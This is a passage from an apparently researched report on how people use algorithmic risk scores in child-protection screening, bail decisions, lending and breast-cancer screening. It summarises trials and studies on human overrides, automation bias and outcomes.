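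Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between wrongly flagged families and unflagged families who had the same true score. The wrongly flagged families were more likely to face an investigation and less likely to receive services afterwards. This suggests some automation bias, though 41 reports are too few to be confident.

The county's rules could explain such a difference. Workers who thought a score was too low could order an investigation on their own, but they needed a supervisor's agreement to override a flag they thought was wrong. The worker and supervisor would then share the blame if the child came to harm.

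Workers could still look up the original records, where the family's history was correct, and many had learned to screen reports before the county had a score. These advantages might not last or exist elsewhere. Staff who start with the software may get less practice at reading the file.

Discretion also affected the racial gap in investigations. With the tool, workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the county had investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. The gap was also 9 points before the launch, so on these figures the tool did not change it.

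Other researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about the tool. An earlier version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that it reduced racial gaps in screening, case openings and removals, according to *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026). Rhema Vaithianathan, a co-author of both papers, helped develop the tool.

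### What workers say about the scores

Researchers rarely hear officials discuss a score, but Douglas County in Colorado let them record the meetings in which small teams screened reports, soon after it introduced a similar tool. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports.

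The teams took notice of very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the software relied too heavily on old records and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score, and no opposition to the tool on principle.

Disregarding the middle scores was reasonable. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance. A score of 11 or 12 therefore gave a team little reason to change a view based on that morning's report. The low number of changed decisions may understate the tool's influence, because team members can also use a score to resolve doubts before anyone states a decision.

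A risk score's influence on decisions can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams that saw the score investigated fewer low-risk reports. The effect was small, did not extend to high-risk reports and weakened after the first few months.

### A trial with 4,681 children

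*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) directly tested whether showing scores to screening teams made children safer, which the findings above do not establish. The trial ran in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a family first appeared in the trial, it was randomly assigned to have its score shown to the screening team or hidden. Families kept their assignment if they were reported again, so that the control group would go without scores throughout. Changes in family structure still made the tool available for 80 control-group children.

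Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to reach a unanimous decision. The software estimated a child's chance of entering foster care within two years and displayed it as a score from 1 to 20. The chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. The model used past records but not the new allegation. Teams could choose whether to look at the score, and according to their notes they did in at least 73% of decisions.

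Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the group without scores. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, which met the standard (p = 0.046).

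The index is less conclusive than that figure suggests, because the researchers registered its six measures in advance but not how they would combine them. All six moved in the right direction, and other ways of combining them gave similar results, though one was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The trial found no clear effect on later reports or on removals, and it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. It is good evidence of a benefit, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

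### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the risk scores. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. The benefit appears to have come from teams choosing different children to investigate at each level of risk.

If teams choose well which reports to investigate, the children whose reports they close should come to less harm. These children did have fewer harm-related hospital visits later when the team had seen a score. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the control group. The investigators did not use the score, so the difference probably came from the teams' choices.

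When teams had a score, their notes mentioned siblings and custody more often. For children with longer histories, the notes also used more words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the software helped by sparing teams some of the work of piecing together a family's past, which left more time to consider what had changed. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the team had noted that something was unclear.

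A team might sensibly close a report with a score of 20, the highest, because the score predicts how much danger a child is in, not how much another visit would help. The county had already investigated 30% of the children with this score in the previous year. If a new report about one of them describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, another investigation may achieve little.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

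The trial had no group in which software made the decisions, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how such a group would have fared:

1. They ranked the control-group children by score and assumed that the software would investigate the top 30%.
2. Where the software and the workers would have made the same choice, they used what actually happened to the child.
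3. Where workers had investigated and the software would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the software.
4. Where workers had closed the report and the software would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm. They did not let the result fall below the level for a child with no hospital visits.

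For example, if a child's harm index was 0.8 and an investigation would have reduced it by 0.5, the estimate for that child would be 0.3. Nobody knows the true benefit of an investigation, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a range of values.

Teams with a score did slightly better than this best case for the software at every level of benefit the researchers considered realistic, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the paper's abstract, people and software together "would outperform" automation. The estimate supports only the weaker claim that the software would have had no clear advantage, even on generous assumptions. It also assumes that an investigation helps every child equally, and it concerns a model that had no information about the new allegation, so a better-informed model might still do better than the teams.

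The researchers also checked whether a rule like Allegheny's, requiring investigation above a certain score, would have helped. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams could see the score, the difference was only 0.1. A mandatory rule might therefore have protected some children when teams worked without a score, but it would have added little once teams had one.

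### Northampton County: following the highest scores

A second trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, had different results. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors with access to a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but treated lower-risk cases much as before. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

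| | Colorado trial | Northampton trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the score | Teams screening new reports | Supervisors overseeing cases |
| Effect on the highest-scored children | No more investigations than before | More services and foster care |
| Main sign of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

Both agencies kept human discretion and saw signs of improvement, although in Northampton decisions also moved closer to the score. The two jobs may call for different uses of discretion. Colorado teams had to judge new allegations that the software had not considered, while a Northampton supervisor choosing which cases to watch more closely may have had less new information to weigh against the score.

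In Northampton, foster placements could reduce later reports even if some placements were unnecessary, because a child in foster care spends less time with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might otherwise report. Hospital records, like those used in the Colorado trial, would help to show whether the children were safer.

### How bail recommendations work

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that most of the tools are simple points scales based on factors such as age and criminal record. The review cites area under the curve figures of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1, so the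 tools leave many errors for a judge to correct.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city corrected a bail algorithm's recommendations, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of the total, and some form of release for everyone else.

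The judges could override the tool's recommendation for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants whom it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. The recommendations still influenced their decisions, since release rates dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched to detention.

Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and the facts behind them, along with details the tool did not use, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's housing situation and any concerns raised by a pretrial officer.

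### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

A judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer of them arrested again, even if the judge is no better at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 800 with the lowest risk scores.

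Some of those 800 would be people the judge had detained, and nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court. The researchers got around this by using the court's rota. The judge a defendant saw depended on the shift, so assignment within a shift was close to random, and different judges faced similar defendants.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90% of similar defendants, and the figure is 13%. If the trend is linear, the figure would be 14% for a judge who released everyone, which estimates the risk for the whole group, including people whom some judges detained. The researchers could estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate by repeating this calculation for different score cut-offs.

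The estimate relies on extrapolating a trend beyond the data, but often not far beyond, because many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-scoring groups. Several other methods of extrapolation gave similar results. Without the near-random rota, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

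Those shares are more reliable than a conclusion about any one judge, because most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to support one. A court could not use those estimates as they stand to decide which judges should keep their discretion.

### What the better judges did

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. The defendants for whom they overrode it also had similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

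The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will cause trouble, and too little to the more informative warnings about specific dangers in the pretrial officer's report. In a survey, the worse judges rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

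The worse judges also required money bail more often, while the better judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. Money bail can keep a harmless but poor defendant in jail and let a dangerous one with savings go free.

The worse judges also overreacted to cases in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. After hearing such a case, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which did not improve their results.

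One objection is that the judges may have had goals other than preventing missed court dates and new arrests. A judge might care mainly about violence, for instance, and accept more missed court dates. But the researchers found similar results when they counted only violent arrests, and when they analysed defendants separately by race, age and charge. The city's law also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so even if other goals explain some decisions, they are a poor defence of them.

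### Kentucky and the Public Safety Assessment

Overrides can also lead to different outcomes for defendants with the same risk score. The economist Alex Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky judges began receiving risk scores for bail decisions. Fogliato and colleagues summarise two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

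In another study, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame if someone they release on the software's advice offends again. If so, judges may follow bad advice as readily as good advice, because either reduces the blame they expect.

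The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known American bail tools, adds up points for nine factors. The weights appear to come from a standard statistical model, rounded to whole numbers. Imai and colleagues (2023) evaluated the tool in a randomized trial, normally the best kind of evidence, but Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge. Eiermann and colleagues cite the trial among studies in which the effects of risk scores were uneven, modest or not statistically significant.

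A trial with one judge can show how that judge responds to a score, but not how judges in general respond. The differences among the 62 judges suggest that this limitation matters a great deal. Human discretion might have looked valuable in a trial with one of the better judges, but would have looked harmful with almost any of the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

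### Why the child-protection workers seem to do better

The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Colorado trial compared teams with and without a score and found that the score helped. The bail study compared judges who had a score with the algorithm alone and found that most judges did worse. Both findings could be true in the same office. The bail judges may have made better decisions with the score than without it, and the Colorado teams' advantage over the algorithm alone was too small to be sure of.

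Private information is the most convincing explanation for any difference that remains. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had just reported, which the software did not use and which was often the most important fact in the case. The designers had deliberately limited the tool to family history, so workers knew what it left out and what they could add. The bail judges had less extra information, and most used it badly. But the better judges beat the algorithm with the same reports, so extra information is not enough if a person cannot tell which parts matter.

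Group discussion may also have helped. A team member who overreacts to a recent tragedy has to persuade several colleagues, while a bail judge can act on the same reaction alone. Direct evidence that discussion helps is weak. In Colorado, larger teams reduced some of the gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, and the researchers could not detect a difference in how much harm children suffered. In Allegheny, individual call workers made the first decision and still avoided many of the software's mistakes.

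Feedback probably explains less, because it is one-sided in both jobs. Judges may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but they never learn which jailed defendants would have caused no trouble. Child-protection agencies attract publicity when a child dies after staff closed a report, but seldom when they investigate a family needlessly. Officials in both jobs can therefore become more cautious without becoming more accurate.

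The outcome measures also suited the software better in the bail study than in the child protection study. The bail algorithm predicted missed court dates and new arrests, and the researchers evaluated all decisions by those outcomes. The Colorado model predicted foster care placement, but the researchers measured hospital visits, so workers could improve the result by noticing dangers the model was not designed to predict.

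The Colorado researchers could observe outcomes that the bail researchers had to estimate. Hospital records exist for children whether or not anyone investigates, but no record shows what a detained defendant would have done if free. The Colorado researchers still missed any harm that never brought a child to hospital.

A court could test the group explanation by randomly assigning some bail cases to pairs of judges who must agree. If the pairs released as many people as judges working alone, and fewer of those people missed court or were arrested, discussion would account for some of the improvement.

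## Lending: which applications reach a human and what the human may change

Many lenders use software to approve the safest applications and refuse the riskiest, and leave only the doubtful ones to staff. A loan officer may therefore see only a minority of applicants, whereas a bail judge sees every defendant, whatever the risk score.

### Two thresholds and a middle band

A lender can set two score thresholds for loan applications. The software refuses applications that score below the lower threshold and approves those that reach the upper one. The rest go to an underwriter, an employee who judges how risky a loan is and decides whether to make it and on what terms.

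In this invented example, 1,000 people apply for loans, and the software scores each from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a better chance of repayment. The table keeps the applicants the same and changes only the thresholds.

| Refuse below | Approve from | Refused by software | Sent to an underwriter | Approved by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 750 | 150 |
| 40 | 70 | 250 | 450 | 300 |
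| 50 | 70 | 375 | 325 | 300 |
| 50 | 60 | 375 | 150 | 475 |

Moving the thresholds from 40 and 70 to 50 and 60 cuts the number of applications that underwriters review from 450 to 150. The software now decides the other 300, refusing 125 with scores in the forties and approving 175 with scores in the sixties. The underwriters' formal authority over the applications they receive has not changed.

Staff costs give lenders a reason to narrow the band. Most underwriters can process 80 to 120 car-loan applications a month, according to dotData, a software vendor. If 1,000 applications arrive every month and each underwriter handles 100, a lender needs four or five underwriters for the wider band and one or two for the narrower one. ezbob, another vendor, reports that at some lenders its software has decided more than 60% of applications without a person. Both companies sell automation, so their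 figures may be biased in its favor.

If a lender instead kept all its underwriters and gave them three times as long for each file, the extra time would not make up for the cases they no longer see. Suppose a single cut-off of 55 would misclassify 100 of the 1,000 applicants, with 60 of those errors at scores from 40 to 69 and 24 at scores from 50 to 59. Underwriters reviewing the wider band would correct 30 errors if they caught half of them, while those reviewing only the narrower band could correct at most 24.

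Errors below the lower threshold are also the hardest to find, because the lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, just as a judge who jails a defendant never sees what the defendant would have done if released. To find out, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Someone outside the lender may even make the effective decision. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a score bought from another company can itself count as the decision.

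### A slider for the credit limit

Once an application reaches a person, the lender must also decide how far that person may depart from the recommendation. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of making such departures easier. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose machine learning model predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many for its staff to study individually.

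Most of these suppliers needed a Credit2B report on file before they could approve credit. Some had to follow the recommended limit, while others could depart from it a little, or with a senior manager's approval. On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider, initially set to the recommended limit. Staff could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. None of the suppliers knew they were part of an experiment.

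The slider made it easier for staff to disagree with the limit, though it gave them no new information about customers. They could move it to change the limit in the report itself, and the adjusted report still satisfied the supplier's approval process. Polish job centres, by contrast, made clerks justify each change.

Nobody knows how often staff used the slider, because Credit2B's system did not save the adjustments. The researchers instead measured the gap between the credit each customer actually had and the recommended limit. That gap averaged 62%, though a quarter of loans had almost no gap. It grew 18% more at suppliers with the slider than at the others. In the first month, the average gap grew by more than 20% at 99% of the suppliers with the slider.

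These suppliers made many small cuts to customers' credit and a smaller number of large increases, without lending more in total. For example, a supplier might take $500 of credit from each of 20 customers to give one promising customer another $10,000. Before the change, more than half of their credit went to the customers with the best scores. Afterwards, they moved some of it to customers the model rated lower.

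Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more at suppliers with the slider than in the control group. These suppliers also became less likely to send a debt to a collection agency, and their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, improved by 2 to 3 points out of 100 relative to the control group. New orders rose 68% more than in the control group, a very large effect for such a short period. The order data partly consist of customers' own projections.

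The improvement in payments came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For listed companies and private ones with social media accounts, suppliers did no better with the slider than without it. The files that suppliers had uploaded contained comments more often for customers whose credit differed most from the recommendation. One customer had promised to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms", which a model trained on payment records would not have taken into account.

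### Doubts about the slider's effect

The researchers found that adjustments were larger for newer customers, although a supplier presumably learns more about a customer over time. They attribute this to suppliers investigating new customers closely, while the model has few past payments to learn from. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, considers another possibility, that the slider drew attention to the credit limit. If so, some of the gain would come from prompting staff to think about a customer at all, and an on-screen reminder might have the same effect.

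Results for customers with many competing suppliers are uncertain too. In the 2019 draft, these customers' payments got worse when suppliers had the slider. The researchers attribute this to suppliers accepting more risk to win sales. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets. The researchers also chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The random assignment still makes it likely that the slider improved payment overall, at least for a couple of months.

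### Car loans: people against software

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a lender that had software do the whole of an underwriter's job. The lender bought loans that American car dealers had arranged, mostly for people with poor credit. An early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), describes the process:

1. A dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders.
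2. The lender assigns the application at random to a human underwriter or to the software, each with a 50% chance.
3. The underwriter or the software accepts or rejects the application and, if it accepts, bids for the loan by setting an interest rate and a price.
4. The dealer chooses among the lenders' bids, and the winning lender checks the buyer's details before paying.

The study covered about 140,000 loans. Loans underwritten by software earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms. In the draft, 23.5% of the loans made by people defaulted, so the loans underwritten by software had about 16 fewer defaults per 1,000.

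People and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. People did worse as loans became riskier and more complicated, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. In the draft, the software's profit advantage doubled to about 21% for borrowers who had a low credit score, high debt relative to income and a past bankruptcy. This is awkward for lenders that use a middle band, because they automate the easy cases, where people did about as well as the software, and give people the difficult ones.

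Pay may partly explain this. Underwriters earned commission, and they had to beat other lenders' offers to make a loan. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points lower than the software's, which helped them win loans but reduced the profit on each.

For risky borrowers, the lender also restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 for a car worth $10,000. The human underwriters' loans clustered at exactly that limit. According to the draft, people were 6.4 times as likely as the software to accept loans just below it, and borrowers with such loans were 40% more likely to default within three years when a person had made the loan. The extra defaults suggest that underwriters were using the limit to get doubtful loans through, although an underwriter who reduces a loan to fit the limit may be following the rule sensibly. Indarte (2021), discussing the paper at a conference,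 also highlighted that people did worst where they had most to gain from manipulation.

The lender randomized applications, but the researchers could see only those that became loans. If people and software accepted different applicants, or won different auctions, the two sets of borrowers may not have been alike. The draft reports that both produced roughly the same number of loans, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The study also measures success by the lender's profit, and some of the software's advantage came from charging borrowers more. It cannot show which method refused more people who would have repaid.

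### What loan officers can add

Like the child-protection and bail studies, the two lending experiments made different comparisons, so they do not contradict each other. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, all the lenders had the model's advice, while Jansen and colleagues compared software with people who did the job in its place. A lender's underwriters could do worse than software when working alone and still improve on its advice when they have information that it lacks.

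At a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses, people made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020 and software made them from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the conference slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Since then, loan officers have decided after seeing the software's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that do not fit a standard form. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

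The officers' written comments make this information unusually easy to study. Another speaker's slides, titled *Discussion*, list examples such as a firm's business prospects, support from the owner's family and explanations for a lawsuit or a gap in cash flow. A lawsuit on file gives a model the same input whether the applicant cheated a customer or is chasing an unpaid bill, but an officer can ask which it is. However, officers may write longer comments about applicants they already favour, so the link between comments and profit provides weaker evidence than a randomized trial would.

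Human underwriters may also be useful when conditions change. Khoei examines why many American car lenders still rely on them despite the apparent advantages of automation, comparing loans just above certain credit-score cut-offs, where lenders mostly automate, with loans just below, where people more often decide. Automated underwriting did better before the COVID-19 pandemic and worse after it began. One possible reason is that a model trained on ordinary years has no examples of a sudden shutdown, while an underwriter can work out that a restaurant worker's February payslips are a poor guide to April income. If so, a lender that dismisses its underwriters after a few good years may need them in the next crisis.

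### Testing explanations on 8,860 people

Lenders could try to improve review by telling people how the software reached its result. Researchers at Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the University of Warwick tested this in an online experiment with 8,860 British adults (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). The participants were members of the public who imagined themselves as applicants, so the results are only indirect evidence about professional underwriters.

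Each participant judged the same five credit decisions and earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrong refusals:

- **Wrong data:** the software counted a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have.
- **Too much weight on one fact:** it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of a debt-collection account.
- **A missing fact:** it ignored an applicant's income of £280,000.

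Participants received one of four explanations at random. The first described all the data available to the software, where they came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second listed only the facts the software had used and how much each mattered. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule, such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept". The table omits the second explanation, which gave results close to those of the third.

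| Share who judged correctly | All available data | Combined explanation | Combined, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Missing fact | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 78% | 75% |

Participants who saw the rule caught an average of 61% of errors (*d* in the review formula), compared with 73% for those who saw the plain description of the data. Both groups overturned an average of 5% of correct decisions (*f*). If a tool erred in 10% of cases and reviewers performed this way, 8.4% of decisions would still be wrong after review with the rule and 7.2% with the data description. A real lender would see a different mix of errors, and people probably look harder for mistakes when a test warns them to expect some.

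Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the software had followed it and stopped asking whether it was a good rule. Michigan's unemployment staff were in a similar position when they worked through a logic tree that treated a failure to respond as fraud. A clear explanation can help someone notice a wrong input, but it may also make them less likely to question a bad rule.

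Participants did not notice the effect. Among those who saw only the data, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups, even though those groups did worse. A lender that asks its underwriters whether they like a new explanation could therefore conclude that it helps when it harms their judgment.

Whether a refusal counted as "wrong" depended on a simplified model of who would fall behind on payments. It was reasonable to accept the refusal of a high earner with a debt in collection, since a real lender might also have refused. The wrong-data case did have an objectively correct answer, and in that case the fuller explanations helped slightly or made no difference.

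Newer designs give the reviewer more to read. In *CredWise* (2026), a prototype, software agents assemble evidence about a loan and a person makes the decision. The system keeps the model's probability, the lender's written policy and the results of database queries separate, so that reviewers do not mistake a generated explanation for company policy. Its developers evaluated each component separately, for example by checking whether the system retrieved the right section of the policy. The FCA experiment is a reason to also test the combined evidence on loan officers, using cases with known errors.

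In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations.

### Earnest: automatic refusals and unrecorded overrides

Earnest, an American company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state's allegations appear in the settlement agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking the law, and no court ruled on the facts.

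According to the state, Earnest used "knockout rules" to automatically refuse anyone who failed a fixed condition. Until June 30, 2023, these rules excluded non-citizens without a green card, the document that grants permanent residence. Earnest applied them before people had submitted a full application, so it had not assessed whether they could repay, and an underwriter would not have seen their cases to consider an exception.

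Applicants who got further received a score that recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. The state alleges that in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override both the decision and the price at their discretion. For example, an underwriter might give a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that such jobs lead to high incomes. That could be useful information about a young borrower with a short credit history. But underwriters had a five-page list of factors with no policy on how to weigh them, and the state says that some applicants with similar finances got different results.

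Earnest also had no practice for recording these exceptions, according to the state. Without records, nobody can calculate an override rate or check whether the law-firm discounts went to people who repaid. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages, but the company could not have measured those biases either.

The problem would have remained without the underwriters. The state alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate their earlier decisions, which would have reproduced their inconsistencies. Until September 2017, the scoring model itself used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state says penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. An underwriter who followed the score would have passed on that disparity.

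American law requires a lender to give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal, but Earnest's software sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the application, allegedly without knowing how it had reached that decision. When staff refused applicants themselves, they chose reasons from a drop-down menu, and if the true reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant who received the wrong reason might have spent months fixing something that had not affected the decision.

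Earnest agreed to drop the green-card rule if any of it was still in use, and to stop using college default rates and school rankings in its models. It must test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, set up an internal oversight team and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions. For human decisions, it must train underwriters in fair-lending law, put controls on overrides and keep records of each decision for at least four years. It must also send the state annual compliance reports for three years after an initial review.

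Earnest must also keep a record of each application's model prediction, how staff or software used it, and the repayment history of any loan that followed. It could use these records to compare defaults on loans the model recommended with defaults on loans underwriters approved against the model's advice.

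## Medical images: AI as filter, second reader and sole reader

Software that reads medical images can determine how much human attention a case gets, much as Earnest's knockout rules refused some borrowers before an underwriter could consider them. Hospitals must also decide when the doctor sees the software's result, because a radiologist who knows a scan's risk score before opening it may read the scan differently from one who learns the score afterwards. In diabetic eye screening, some clinics let software read the images without a human reader.

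### Standard double reading

Breast screening programmes take X-rays, called mammograms, of large numbers of women who have no known cancer. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram and either clear the woman or recall her for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

In Germany the two radiologists read separately. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall the woman. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so even two human readers are not always independent.

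*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so they would like to reserve second readings for the scans most likely to show cancer.

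### MASAI: a risk score sets the number of readers

Sweden's MASAI trial tested this with a program called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the process worked like this:

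1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations meant to fall at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score in their worklist before opening the images. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists had instructions to read the images first and then turn on the marks.
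4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

If the software failed to analyse an examination, which happened 342 times, the woman got standard double reading.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the score first because they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare among low-scoring scans should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that a scan has a high score should miss fewer cancers. The researchers were therefore trying to use the same human tendency that causes automation bias.

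The last row of the table comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which announced the trial's final results in 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
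| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women and did 44% fewer readings. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the reduction in readings equals about 970 hours of work.

The trial tested the whole procedure, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the choice of scans for a second reading. It also involved only 16 radiologists at one unit. Most were very experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, so a programme with newer staff might not get the same results.

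### How often radiologists rejected a high score

The software labelled about the riskiest 1% of examinations "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. They overrode the software in the other 61% of these cases, so they clearly had effective authority over recall. Polish clerks, by comparison, changed fewer than 1% of jobseekers' profiles.

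In the trial's first analysis, of about 80,000 women, the software labelled 490 as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. If the programme had recalled all 490 automatically, another 301 women would have had to return for tests. Whether the radiologists were right to clear those 301 depends on how many later turned out to have cancer.

The same analysis includes 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers among them, about one per 5,000 examinations, and recalled 253 women who did not have cancer. If nobody had read these scans, the programme would have needed only about a third as many readings and would have avoided 41% of its false alarms, but it would have missed six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found.

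The radiologists also had information the software lacked. Women can report a lump or another symptom when they attend, and these reports led to about a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A programme that stopped reading low-scoring scans would need another way to act on these reports.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

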